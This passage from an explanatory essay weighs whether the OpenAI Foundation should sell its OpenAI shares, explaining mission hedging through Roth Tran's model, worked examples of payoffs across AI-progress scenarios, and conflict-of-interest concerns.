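The largest cost of selling could be missing out on future growth. If the Foundation sold $10 billion of stock and OpenAI then rose to five times its value at the sale, future grantees would lose $40 billion, less whatever the new investments earned. Nobody can know in advance whether the stock will rise that much, and its price already reflects investors' hopes for growth. A charity that sells gives up the chance of a much larger fortune in return for protection against losing most of what it has.

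### Mission hedging

One could also argue that keeping its OpenAI stock serves the Foundation's mission. If AI advances faster than expected, society may need more money to deal with the dangers, and OpenAI's shares would probably rise at the same time. The Foundation would then have more money to give when it could do the most good.

Roth Tran (2017), an economist at the Federal Reserve, developed the general theory in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* and called it mission hedging. In her model, a foundation wants to reduce some harm, such as smoking. It chooses its investments, then an unexpected event changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments. The foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a dollar from one asset to another, the expected gain is:

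Cov(U, r) + E[U] × E[r]

Here U is the good that one more dollar would do, and r is the new asset's return minus the old one's. E is the average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when U and r tend to be high together. Even if both assets earn the same on average (E[r] = 0), the foundation gains by holding the one that pays most when money is most useful.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. A dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast. A diversified fund is worth $100 billion in both cases and does 200 billion units of good on average. OpenAI stock is worth $50 billion if progress is slow and $150 billion if it is fast. Its average value is also $100 billion, but it does 250 billion units of good on average.

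Some writers on effective altruism have applied the idea to AI. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* names AI safety as one of the strategy's two most promising uses. For the Foundation, though, the argument depends on two doubtful assumptions.

One assumption is that OpenAI's shares would hold their value when the danger was greatest. But a serious accident could lead governments to shut down OpenAI's products just as the need for safety work became urgent. The next example splits fast progress into two cases, one calm and one with an accident. The stock's average value is still $100 billion.

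| Future | Probability | Good done per dollar | Diversified fund | OpenAI stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | 1 | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Fast and calm | 25% | 2 | $100 billion | $220 billion |
| Fast, with an accident | 25% | 4 | $100 billion | $20 billion |

The diversified fund still does 200 billion units of good on average, but the OpenAI stock now does only 170 billion, because it is almost worthless when money matters most. Holding the stock as a hedge is therefore worse than diversifying. If an accident were so bad that money couldn't help, neither investment would do any good.

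OpenAI's shares could also fall while the risks from AI grew, for example if AI advanced quickly but Anthropic or Google built the most powerful models. And if the Foundation cannot sell its shares quickly, they may not provide cash in time.

*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022) tested whether stocks follow technical progress. Across dozens of industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share prices was only 0.21, where 1 means they moved in step. Semiconductor shares tracked AI test scores barely better than the general stock market did. The essay found that a diversified portfolio with some borrowed money usually did more good than a hedge. Its data predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI's shares have since risen along with its models' abilities, so the link may now be stronger, though a few years of a boom cannot show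 how the shares would behave in a disaster.

The other doubtful assumption is that the investor cannot affect the harm. Roth Tran assumes this in her basic model, which is reasonable for a small health charity that buys tobacco stock. She later relaxes the assumption and cites a model in which a company cleans up only if investors who avoid polluters account for at least 20% of the investment in it. The OpenAI Foundation owns about that share of OpenAI and also appoints its directors. If the Foundation worries that OpenAI is moving too fast, it can tell the company to slow down instead of waiting to profit from the danger.

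Roth Tran also notes that staff whose salaries come from a company's stock might fight that company less hard. Critics fear the same bias at the Foundation. If a hedge makes staff less willing to act, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the extra money.

Mission hedging suits some grants better than others. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". She points out that research on capturing carbon need not hurt oil companies, whereas a successful campaign against smoking lowers tobacco profits. By the same reasoning, OpenAI stock could be a sensible way to pay for pandemic detection, which does not threaten OpenAI, but a poor way to pay for lawsuits against the company. The stock is much less useful as a hedge for disease research, because Alzheimer's patients need help whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

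She suggests that foundations worried about their influence should buy related assets that they cannot affect. The OpenAI Foundation could replace its OpenAI shares with small stakes in chipmakers and other AI companies, which would probably also gain if AI advanced quickly. A damaging audit of ChatGPT would cost the foundation very little, but it would still lose money if a new law or a court slowed down the whole industry.
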